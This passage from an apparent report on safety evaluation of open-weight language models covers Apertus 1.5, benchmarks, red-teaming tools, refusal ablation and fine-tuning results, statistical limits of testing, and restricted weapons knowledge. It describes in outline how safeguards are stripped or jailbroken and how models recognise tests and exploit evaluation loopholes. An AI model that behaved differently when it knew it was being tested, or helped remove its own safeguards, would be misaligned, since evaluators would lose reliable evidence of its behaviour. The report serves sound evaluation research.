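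The most direct test of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The larger Apertus model scored almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released in 2024. This supports the view that Apertus added little hazardous knowledge to what people could already download, though a multiple-choice score can't show whether a model would help with weapons or hacking in practice.

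Version 1.5 also accepts images, which attackers can use to elicit harmful responses. On a benchmark of harmful requests that use images, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time against the smaller model and 28.5% against the larger. The rates for four other open models ranged from 18.0% for Gemma 4 12B to 52.1% for EuroVLM-9B. Xu and colleagues consider Apertus normal for its size, but the smaller model did worse than three of those four models.

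### What the testers found by hand

With its refusals suppressed, Apertus 1.5 produced realistic-looking recipes for indiscriminate weapons. None contained enough information to make the weapon at home or added anything to what is on the web. The ordinary version refused less often in Serbian than in the other languages. The testers did not think this affected the release decision, which makes sense given how little an attacker could gain from the version without refusals. They found no useful military information in either version.

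Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland reported that the Apertus models had limited use for hacking and were well behind other common open-weight models. They also did not follow fixed output formats reliably enough for an attacker to automate them. The second weakness offers less protection than the first because further training could correct it. The Apertus team's training raised the larger model's score on a test of calling software tools from 58.0% to 70.1% between versions.

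The testers studied how the model responded to requests for help with sexual abuse, including abuse of children, using a benchmark that researchers had derived from Swiss Supreme Court decisions. The decisions describe real crimes, so the test covers the kinds of help that offenders might want. Apertus 1.5 refused more of the requests than version 1.0 did. With its refusals suppressed, it was no more compliant than similar altered models that people could already download.

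To test whether the models could aid influence campaigns, the team asked them to write social media posts, short articles and false biographies in several less common languages. Free online detectors identified the text as machine-written. This helps platforms that check posts, but most readers don't run a detector, and the test did not measure whether people believed the text.

The models also did worse in Serbian on the tests of everyday harm. Except in Serbian, they consistently warned users about dangerous health advice and almost always rejected an invented lawsuit against a real person. The team accepted both faults because Apertus still did better than other open models. The weakness may well extend to other languages. The first version's training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and the models did worse on several tests in the only one the testers chose to represent those with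 little data.

Many of these judgements are about marginal risk, because they compare Apertus with models already public. If other developers release more dangerous models, a future Apertus could pass review with abilities that would have blocked this one's release.

### What the review left out

The weapons tests assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home. Xu and colleagues excluded biological weapons because they need specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. They argue that tests for these weapons matter for frontier models but are not a priority for a medium-sized one. Yet their summary of risks lists the whole category of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as "evaluated".

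Leaving out nuclear weapons is easy to defend, since information is far from the main obstacle to making one. The case for leaving out biology is weaker because some people who might misuse a model already have access to a laboratory, and large developers devote much of their testing to biological misuse. WMDP includes biology questions, but the report gives only one score for all the benchmark's subjects. Spiez Laboratory has the expertise to fill the gap, but Xu and colleagues attribute no finding to it, so readers can't tell whether it tested biology or what it concluded.

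The project does not publish its criteria for the manual tests because they could help someone with bad intentions. It offers the full review on request. Withholding the criteria is sensible, but the public account gives mostly verdicts and omits the number of prompts and the share of answers that caused concern. Outsiders can repeat the benchmarks on the published weights but cannot check the manual tests, which the project relied on to decide whether the models were safe to release.

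The testing also had gaps outside weapons. The team did not finish adding a benchmark on emotional attachment to chatbots in time. It only partly tested for encouragement of suicide and self-harm, and withheld its manual results because it was not sure they measured the right thing. It did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. A public chatbot is more likely to cause harm by giving bad advice to someone in distress than by helping someone make a chemical weapon at home. Xu and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing these omissions.

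Users also had to wait for the results. When the models came out on 24 July 2026, swiss-ai named several safety benchmarks on the page for the smaller one, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, but gave no scores and promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". The report includes a measurement from 16 September, so it appeared more than seven weeks after the release. Until then, users had to trust that the review had gone well. However, downloaders had to agree to an acceptable use policy and give their contact details, which lets the project tell them about updates.

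Early access did lead to changes in another part of the release. A month before the models came out, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried them to see whether they were ready for practical use. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model sometimes called a software tool and then made up the tool's answer. The team fixed this before release. The published account of the safety review gives no example of outsiders finding a problem that the team then fixed.

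### How unusual is Apertus?

Much richer developers have often disclosed less. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) looked at what three leading makers of open models had published by mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed CBRN weapon risks but gave neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 had a brief section showing that the model rarely complied with requests about topics such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

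Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports for frontier open-weight models also included no tests of altered versions. The only frontier model they knew of whose developer had reported training it to be harmful before release was gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab has since tested variants of Inkling with refusals suppressed, but has not published the scores. Apertus 1.5 is less capable than these models, but its developers have described their tests of altered versions more fully than most large companies had.

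These surveys cover large developers, so they provide little information about how most universities and volunteer groups review their models. A 2025 benchmark comparison by Hernández-Cano and colleagues on the Apertus team provides partial evidence. The team tested the other models after they had come out, so the scores don't show what each developer had checked beforehand. Among the fully open models, many of them from public or community projects, HarmBench attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against Marin, a community model that began at Stanford, and 6.0% against the European EuroLLM-9B. The rate was 45.3% for Teuken, from a German-led public project, and 51.1% for Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Models from large companies varied almost as widely, from 10.6% for Qwen2.5-72B to 49.4% for Gemma 3 27B, so a small developer's model doesn't necessarily refuse fewer harmful requests than a large company's.

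University ethics boards can stop a study, but they mostly protect research participants. Training a model on public text usually involves no participants, so a board may never see the project. Under US federal rules, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks they weigh, and misuse of a published model would generally fall under that exclusion. An uplift study does recruit people and would normally need a board's approval, but the board would consider the volunteers' safety in the laboratory, and someone else would have to decide whether to release the model.

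## What can cheap automated tests establish?

A small developer without access to a virologist can still run automated tests. One engineer can set them up in a week or two with free software. The results are precise percentages, which support some claims about a release candidate well and others hardly at all.

### From prompt to score

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model complies with harmful requests. It collects 300 of them, and a program sends each one to the model and saves the answer. The program then passes the request and the answer to a second language model, called the judge, with written instructions on what counts as compliance. If the judge marks six of the 300 answers as compliant, the model's compliance rate is 2%.

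This score depends on the standing instructions the developer gives the model, the maximum length of an answer and the number of times each question is asked. The developer also has to use the text format that the model learned in training. With the wrong format, a capable model may produce gibberish, which the judge will count as harmless. Reading a few dozen answers before looking at the score will catch many mistakes of this kind.

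Multiple-choice tests need no judge, because a program can check each answer against a key. But refusals can still distort the scores, as when gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test that it refused to answer. The Safety Gap Toolkit, a free package by Dombrowski and colleagues for testing open models with and without safeguards, avoids this problem. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and takes the most probable letter as the answer, even if the model would most probably have refused.

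### What three common benchmarks measure

HarmBench, from 2024, describes 510 harmful behaviours in areas such as cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. Testers can combine them with different attacks, from a plain request to a program that searches for wording that works. The score is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, so it means little unless the developer also names the attack. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model, for example, resisted direct requests far better than jailbreaks.

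AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to self-harm and bad medical or legal advice. Judge models flag answers that break the rules, and the system under test receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

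WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. They are harmless in themselves but cover background knowledge useful for making a weapon or breaking into a computer. One is about why a Windows computer has stored only one of two possible kinds of password record. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right.

HarmBench and AILuminate measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests, and WMDP measures part of its knowledge of dangerous subjects. None of the three measures whether a person could complete a dangerous project with the model's help.

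### The free tools and their upkeep

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes Inspect, a general framework for writing and running tests. It can hold conversations over several turns, give the model tools and have another model grade the answers. The package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) advertises more than 200 ready-made evaluations. That version, released on 26 September 2026, was the tenth that month. Frequent updates are a good sign, but they may change the results, so a developer should publish the version number along with its scores.

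Inspect Evals, a companion library, now belongs to Generality Labs, a London nonprofit. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), dated 23 November, requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, so a developer who had not updated Inspect since September could not use it. The hardware needs are modest. The maintainers recommend 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and most tests run in half a gigabyte of memory, though a few need 32 gigabytes. These figures exclude the model under test, which is usually the expensive part. AISI has also published a playbook and some of the software behind its own evaluations to make testing easier for others.

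NVIDIA's garak works like the scanners that check a computer network for known weaknesses. Each of its "probes" sends a family of prompts, "detectors" check the answers for signs of failure, and the program reports a failure rate, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The probes include well-known jailbreaks, requests for malware, instructions disguised by text encoding and attempts to make a model repeat its training data. *Garak*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists version 0.17.0, from September 2026, as a recent release and cautions that running every probe can take hours.

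PyRIT, from Microsoft, automates multi-turn attacks. Its users combine attack techniques with "converters", which rewrite a prompt, and "scorers", which grade the answer. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, version 1.0.0 appeared on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September. When Microsoft introduced the tool in 2024, it wrote that automation helps with scale but does not replace manual probing.

Petri tests for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. The user describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test. The auditor can send messages, invent tools and make up their results, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. With the third version,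 Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool would not depend on any AI company. Version 3.0.3 was released on 23 April 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for inspect-petri* (2026), and Meridian Labs lists later changes.

All four tools are therefore in active use and free to download. A developer still has to pay for computing, including running the auditor and judge models, and someone has to interpret the output.

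### What 300 clean answers prove

A model that refuses every request in a test may still comply with some requests of the same kind. If its real rate of compliance is p, the chance that it refuses one request is 1 − p, and the chance that it refuses n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The highest rate reasonably compatible with n straight refusals is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, that value is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n, which statisticians round to 3/n and call the rule of three.

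If a model gets through n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 trials, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. The 300-trial figure is easy to check, because a model that complied 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for one compliant answer in 300 trials.

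Even at a rate of 1%, a model that received a million such requests would comply with 10,000 of them. Nobody knows how many requests an open model receives.

Developers can also easily count too many trials. NVIDIA's garak generates ten answers per prompt by default, so 840 clean answers out of 840 come from only 84 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If they always agreed, the developer would have only 84 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.6% instead of 0.36%. The right figure is somewhere in between. Splitting a test across many subjects also leaves fewer trials for each one. If a developer spreads 300 prompts evenly over 12 hazards, only 25 cover weapons, and a clean run on those is still consistent with a failure rate of about 12%.

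Comparisons between models need large samples too. If one model complies with 10% of 300 requests and another with 15%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the second model may be no worse than the first.

### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The rule of three describes the average failure rate over prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. An attacker needs only one prompt that works and can search for it instead of drawing prompts at random.

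Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If the model's true failure rate is 1%, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same formula as before. A developer that sees no failures in 300 trials therefore can't rule out a failure rate at which an attacker making the same number of attempts would very likely succeed.

Most attackers will do better than that, because they can adjust their wording after each failure or copy a jailbreak someone else found. The test may omit a jailbreak that works every time, in which case the developer measures a rate of 0% while an attacker who uses it always succeeds. Running 3,000 more prompts of the same kind would shrink the bound but wouldn't help the developer find that jailbreak.

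Automated red-teaming is more informative because the program also searches for attacks. But if it finds nothing, that shows only that this program found nothing with that amount of searching. One of garak's probes, which NVIDIA describes as a prototype, uses an attacking model based on GPT-2, released in 2019. A model that withstands this probe might not withstand a human attacker or a search on the scale of OpenAI's.

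An attacker can also skip the search and alter an open model's weights, and a bound measured on the released version does not apply to the altered one.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit's results

Dombrowski and colleagues used their toolkit on two open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by refusal ablation, the weight-editing method that the Apertus team later used.

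To measure willingness, the researchers had a language model write questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A second model removed those it classified as safe, which left 1,111 questions. A judge then decided whether each tested model had complied. To measure knowledge, the researchers used the WMDP benchmark.

They multiplied the two results to estimate "effective dangerous capability". A model that answers 80% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with half of the dangerous requests would score 40%. The safety gap is the difference between the altered model's score and the released model's.

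The table gives the biology results as percentages. The combined scores are products of the rounded figures that the researchers published.

| Model | WMDP biology | Complied, as released | Complied, refusals ablated | Combined, as released | Combined, refusals ablated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 2 | 67 | 1 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 3 | 85 | 2 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 73 |
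| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 18 | 99 | 15 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 | 75 | 92 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 43 | 99 | 32 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 20 | 100 | 16 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84 | 21 | 98 | 18 | 82 |

Ablation made the models far more compliant but changed their WMDP scores by at most two points. The safeguards had made the models refuse more requests without removing their knowledge. In both families, the gap between the released and ablated versions was much wider for the largest models than for the smallest.

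The Qwen results show that testing only the released versions can badly mislead a developer about which model to worry about. Among the released Qwen models in the table, the smallest has the highest combined score, at 50%, and the two largest have the lowest, because they refuse more. After ablation, the order reverses.

Scores rise with model size because larger models know more and, in the Llama family, because removing refusals also worked better on them. The 1B model still refused a third of the requests after ablation. The researchers couldn't ablate the 405B model, so the fairest comparison across the whole family uses the versions they fine-tuned on harmful examples. Among those, the combined score rose from 33% for the 1B model to 68% for the 405B model. The WMDP score rose from 57% to 85%, which understates the increase because guessing alone earns 25%. After correcting for guessing,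 the 1B model knew the answers to 43% of the questions and the 405B model knew 80%.

Harmless fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. The researchers trained the Llama 8B model on 50 conversations in which every answer was safe, and many of the answers were refusals. Its compliance with the biology requests rose from 0% to 74%. With 1,000 such conversations, it reached 86%. People download open models largely to fine-tune them, so a developer can't assume that a model's refusal score will stay the same after release.

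A small developer can afford this kind of test. The toolkit runs on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, which would cost $16 an hour at the price Ai2 used in its estimate. That machine can handle altering models of up to about 300 billion parameters, which includes Apertus and OLMo but not Inkling.

The combined score is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its knowledge of harmless ones, and no one checks whether the dangerous answers are correct. If models are less accurate on dangerous questions than on harmless ones, the score is too high. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could help an attacker. Some of their own questions also fit the subject poorly. One in the chemistry set is about an antidote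 to strychnine, which has little to do with weapons of mass destruction.

### When does a low score count as evidence of safety?

A model can score poorly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. This failure, called under-elicitation, is especially likely when a developer has little time or money for testing.

A low score is better evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test rarely misses that ability. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance its model has some dangerous ability. If the test would miss the ability half the time, a low score reduces that chance only to 11%. A low score on a test that misses the ability one time in 20 would reduce it to about 1%. In practice, developers seldom know how often their tests miss, so they have to argue from how much effort they put into testing.

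The Safety Gap experiments include several examples of weak elicitation. Fine-tuning the Llama 8B model on harmful examples made it compliant but also damaged it. Its score for answering trivia questions in its own words fell from 93% to 70%, compared with 92% after ablation. Its score on WMDP biology, a multiple-choice test, stayed at 73%, so a developer that ran only that test would not have noticed the damage. For the smallest Qwen model, ablation failed altogether, and fine-tuning on harmful requests lowered compliance from 74% to 51%. A developer that tried only one method could easily have reported a model as less dangerous than it was.

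Casper and colleagues note that small differences in training settings can decide whether an attack on a model's safeguards succeeds, and that existing toolkits cover only some of the ways to alter a model. Longer reasoning or fine-tuning on a few examples can also raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. Testing every combination would cost too much, but an attacker can stop at the first one that works, and a single fine-tuning run may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

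A low WMDP score means that a model can't recall the tested facts unaided, but it doesn't show how the model would do with a web browser. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

A small developer can improve its elicitation without much expense. It can try both ways of removing refusals, confirm that the altered model still writes sensible answers, give it a search tool and plenty of room to reason, and report the best result instead of the average. If the model still does badly after that, the result is some evidence that it lacks the capability being tested, particularly if it is a small model that was unlikely to know much.

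A high knowledge score is a good reason to call in specialists, but it is not enough to conclude that a model is dangerous. The one-billion-parameter Llama model got 57% on WMDP biology, more than twice the score for guessing, yet such a small model would struggle to guide anyone through months of laboratory work. Recognising the right option among four is much easier than noticing that a culture has gone wrong and working out why. In the largest uplift study, novices with language models did not complete the core laboratory tasks more often than novices with the internet alone.

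### Judges make mistakes

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which ten are harmful, and the judge catches nine of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It will flag about 59 answers in total, so the developer would publish a failure rate of 5.9% when the real rate is 1%.

The rule of three gives a weaker limit when the judge misses harmful answers. If the judge catches a share s of them, n trials with no flagged answers limit the real failure rate to 3/(s × n). With a judge that catches 60%, 300 such trials limit the rate to 1.7% instead of 1%.

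Dombrowski and colleagues used the automated judge that comes with StrongREJECT, which they say matches human ratings of harmfulness as well as any other available judge. But agreement with ordinary readers is of limited use in chemistry or virology. The judge can detect an attempt to help, but it may rate a confident procedure as harmful when the procedure would never work. It may also miss the harm in a short, dull answer that contains the one detail a specialist would have wanted.

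The easiest remedy is for someone to read a random sample of answers, including ones the judge passed. By the rule of three, if a person reads 300 randomly chosen passed answers and finds no compliance, the judge is probably missing it in fewer than 1% of the answers it passes. Reading them takes about a day and needs no scientific training if the reader checks only whether the model refused. Deciding whether an answer would really help an attacker takes an expert.

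### Old questions and neglected languages

Developers train models on internet text, which includes published test questions. The effect of this contamination depends on the test. If a model has memorised WMDP's answers, it will look more knowledgeable than it is, and the developer will be too cautious. A model will look safer than it is if it has learned to refuse the exact requests in HarmBench or the best-known jailbreaks. Rubinlake makes this point about garak, since many developers have trained their models to resist its older prompts. Groups such as Ai2 and the Apertus team, which keep and publish their training data, can at least search it for the test questions.

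A benchmark also stops being useful once most models do well on it, as with the nearly equal StrongREJECT scores in Inkling's card. A developer that reports only such a score tells readers very little about its model, even if the score is correct.

Most widely used tests are in English, and their results don't necessarily carry over to other languages, as the Apertus team found with Serbian. Serbian prompts come from a different distribution than English ones, so 300 clean answers in English put no upper bound on the failure rate in Serbian.

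Machine translation is a cheap way to produce the extra prompts. But a bad translation can turn a dangerous request into a harmless or meaningless one, and the judge may also be less accurate in a language with little training data. Someone who speaks the language has to check both the translations and the judge's verdicts. A volunteer group with members in many countries may find this easier than a startup would.

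### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic explains that once a model knows it is being tested, researchers can no longer see how it would behave in general.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most in tests of behaviour, such as Petri's. Any model can tell that a multiple-choice question is a test, and that does no harm unless the model deliberately answers badly. But a scenario meant to reveal deception is worthless if the model behaves well only because it recognises the scenario as a test.

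Anthropic's answer is Dish, an add-on for Petri that runs a scenario with the standing instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. This suits a company that runs its own product. A developer of open weights can copy one likely use, but not the thousands of setups that other people will build around its model.

If a model writes out its reasoning, a developer can search the saved transcripts for remarks about being tested at almost no cost. If such remarks are common, good behaviour in that test is weak evidence. Finding none is less informative, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

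### Claims that automated tests can and cannot support

The table applies to a developer that has run automated tests and nothing else.

| Claim | Can automated tests support it? | Conditions or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "The released version refused all 300 of these requests." | Yes | The developer should name the prompts, settings and judge, and check a sample of the verdicts by hand. |
| "It complies with fewer than about 1% of requests like these." | Yes | The 300 trials must be independent and the judge accurate. The claim covers only the same kinds of request in the same language. |
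| "It refuses more often than another model." | Yes | Both models need the same prompts and settings, and the difference must exceed the margin of error. |
| "It knows little about hazardous biology." | Partly | A low score counts only after strong elicitation. It covers recall, not what the model can do with a search tool. |
| "It has little dangerous ability even without its refusals." | Partly | The developer must try several ways of removing refusals and confirm that the altered model still works properly. A better-funded attacker may get more from it. |
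| "Nobody can jailbreak it." | No | A clean test covers the attacks tried, and an attacker can look for others. |
| "It will keep refusing after users fine-tune it." | No | Fifty harmless training examples were enough to undo most of one model's refusals. |
| "It is safe in every language it supports." | No | Each language needs its own prompts and a speaker to check them. |
| "It will behave in use as it did in the test." | No | The model may recognise the test, and users of open weights will run it in other settings. |
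| "It could help someone make a weapon." | No | A high knowledge score is a reason to bring in experts. It does not show practical ability. |
| "It could not help anyone make a weapon." | No | Experts have to judge the answers, and only an uplift study measures the help directly. |

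## Who can test for dangers when the knowledge is restricted?

A developer that can pay for ten specialists may still be unable to test its model properly for weapons risks. Testing requires someone who knows which answers are correct and which missing step would make a procedure fail. Four barriers limit access to that knowledge: experts are scarce, the law keeps some information secret, the owners of good test sets keep them private, and a developer may run legal risks when its model produces hazardous material during a test. Money helps most with the shortage of experts and hardly at all with legal secrecy.

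### Few people can mark the answers

In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of expert red-teaming on Claude Mythos 5.1, done mostly on a version without refusals. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. The model's answers also described practical obstacles as no problem, and its plans changed readily when someone objected. Users who knew enough to challenge the answers caught more of the errors, while others carried them into the next step. A layperson reading the same transcripts would have seen a fluent plan and could easily have overestimated the danger.

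Hiring one specialist doesn't solve this, because specialists can disagree. Chemists on Anthropic's panel rated the model's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could offer. Two found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. A developer that could afford only one chemist might have received either answer.

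### Some answers are secret by law

Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 version of the law. The category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so US officials have treated even a private person's ideas about weapon design as "born secret".

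In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the government can restrict weapons information that someone works out from public sources, and no court seems to have settled the question since. A language model that combined public physics into a workable design could raise it again.

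Staff without clearance therefore can't find out whether a model's answers about weapon design are right, and a cleared tester can't tell them. Ordinary rented computers are also unsuitable for this work. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, announced a cloud built with Amazon (NNSA, 2026). It was the first with agency-wide authorisation for this type of classified data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

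### The best test sets are private

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, made the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Zhang describes it as 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. The experts who took it averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in July 2026. A developer who hired one virologist for a week couldn't produce an equivalent test.

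Owners keep tests like this private so that the answers don't reach attackers or end up in training data. Even the US government needs agreements to use some of these tests. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has agreements with groups including SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and the testing nonprofit METR that cover access to private benchmarks and other data (NIST, 2026).

Keeping a test secret makes its results harder to trust. Zhang notes that secrecy may keep dangerous information from spreading but also prevents outsiders from checking a test's quality or comparing results. A small developer without access can't tell whether the questions are relevant to its model.

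### A test can create legal risks

A successful red-teaming session may leave the developer with a file of working instructions for causing serious harm. In Britain, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A genuine safety test should count as one, but a volunteer may not want to have to establish that in court. US export controls add a problem for universities, because giving certain technical information to a foreign colleague can count as an export even when both people work in the same laboratory.

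The clearest prohibition is on sexual abuse images of children. US law has no general exemption for researchers who produce or possess them, so the developer of an image model can't lawfully generate them to test its safeguards. For weapons, the law usually depends more on intent, who receives the information and whether it is already public. Before testing, a small developer needs legal advice and rules on who can read the transcripts and when to delete them.

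Contracts also affect who can test for dangers. NIST reports that CAISI's agreements with frontier laboratories waive the laboratories' terms of service so that CAISI's testers can jailbreak the models. A small developer can give its own testers the same permission. But if it uses another company's model to write the attacks or judge the answers, it still has to follow that company's terms.

### What Anthropic got from its nuclear partnership

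Anthropic dealt with nuclear secrecy by letting the government do the testing. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones.

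Anthropic says it built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) without either side exchanging secrets or private conversations. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran it on hundreds of invented prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic used the feedback to improve it.

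The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used a little over 300 prompts. Together, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying and only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, the classifier could still have had a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

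Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and make its resources available to "other leading AI companies". A classifier that watches conversations is of little use to an open-weight developer, because users can run the model without it. The warning signs might be more useful, because a developer could use them to remove dangerous material from its training data. But the offer does not include private testing of a startup's or university's model.

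The partnership's present status is unclear. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The order gave agencies six months to phase the technology out, which ended in late August. After the order, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Neither side appears to have announced whether the nuclear tests continue.

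The contents page of Anthropic's February card on Claude Opus 4.6 included radiological and nuclear risks, while that of the July card on Opus 5 listed only chemical and biological evaluations. Anthropic's policy now sets its weapons thresholds for chemical and biological capabilities, which may explain the change.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic for a time. In June an official said that intelligence agencies had tested its Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. But Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had lost access to Mythos during the dispute. If a political dispute can interrupt government testing of a large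 company's model, a small developer shouldn't make its release plans depend on a single agency.

### TRAINS and SecureBio

The US government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024 to combine expertise from across agencies. Its first members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and carry out joint red-teaming. CAISI leads the taskforce, which was still active in May 2026 with participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

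TRAINS passes its findings to national security officials. Frontier laboratories with CAISI agreements can also receive results in confidence to help them improve their safeguards. The public sees little of this work. The taskforce's original remit included nuclear and radiological security, but CAISI's March 2026 summary of its national security evaluations lists only cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. So it is uncertain whether a developer could get a nuclear test through TRAINS, even with an agreement.

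SecureBio works more directly with companies. Besides the VCT, it helped make two long virology tasks and a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks run by synthetic DNA sellers. Anthropic still used all of these in September 2026, though it plans to retire the DNA test. SecureBio has also tested models for OpenAI, including the open-weight model gpt-oss before its release.

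### How the domains differ

The way developers test models suggests that nuclear dangers are the hardest to test for from outside, followed by biological and then cybersecurity dangers, though no published study seems to rank them. Testing a model for nuclear dangers depends most on the state, and testing for biological dangers depends on scarce specialists, but a developer can do much of its cybersecurity testing with public software.

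Anthropic tested Opus 5's cybersecurity abilities on tasks involving the Firefox browser and OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding bugs in open-source programs. A small developer can run public software of this kind on an isolated machine, and a program can often check whether an attack worked. Experts are still useful, as OpenAI found when its test copy of a browser lacked some of the usual protections. Only governments can permit tests on their own classified systems, but a model that fails ordinary public challenges probably doesn't need such a demanding test.

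A program can also check some biology answers once someone has done the laboratory work. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gives models unpublished data on modified viral shells and compares the models' predictions with measured results. Developers have no answer key they can use for most questions about making a weapon, so specialists have to judge the answers.

Testing for chemical dangers also depends on specialists. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming on Opus 5, partly because it considered Mythos 5 the stronger model. It did keep monitoring conversations and blocking dangerous ones. An open-weight developer can't rely on those protections after release, so it has more reason to hire a chemist.

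Wendin Smith of the NNSA told Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for nuclear evaluations. She was describing her own employer, but the secrecy law supports her claim. Developers outside the United States may have even fewer options, since their own governments may not know how to judge a weapon design if they have no nuclear weapons. But as with Apertus, a small developer can justify leaving out nuclear tests more easily than any others.

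### Describing the attacker from public sources

A developer without clearance can still decide which attackers it is worried about. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The information for these descriptions comes from public research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybercrime. RAND, for example, describes one type of attacker as a single person with good security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

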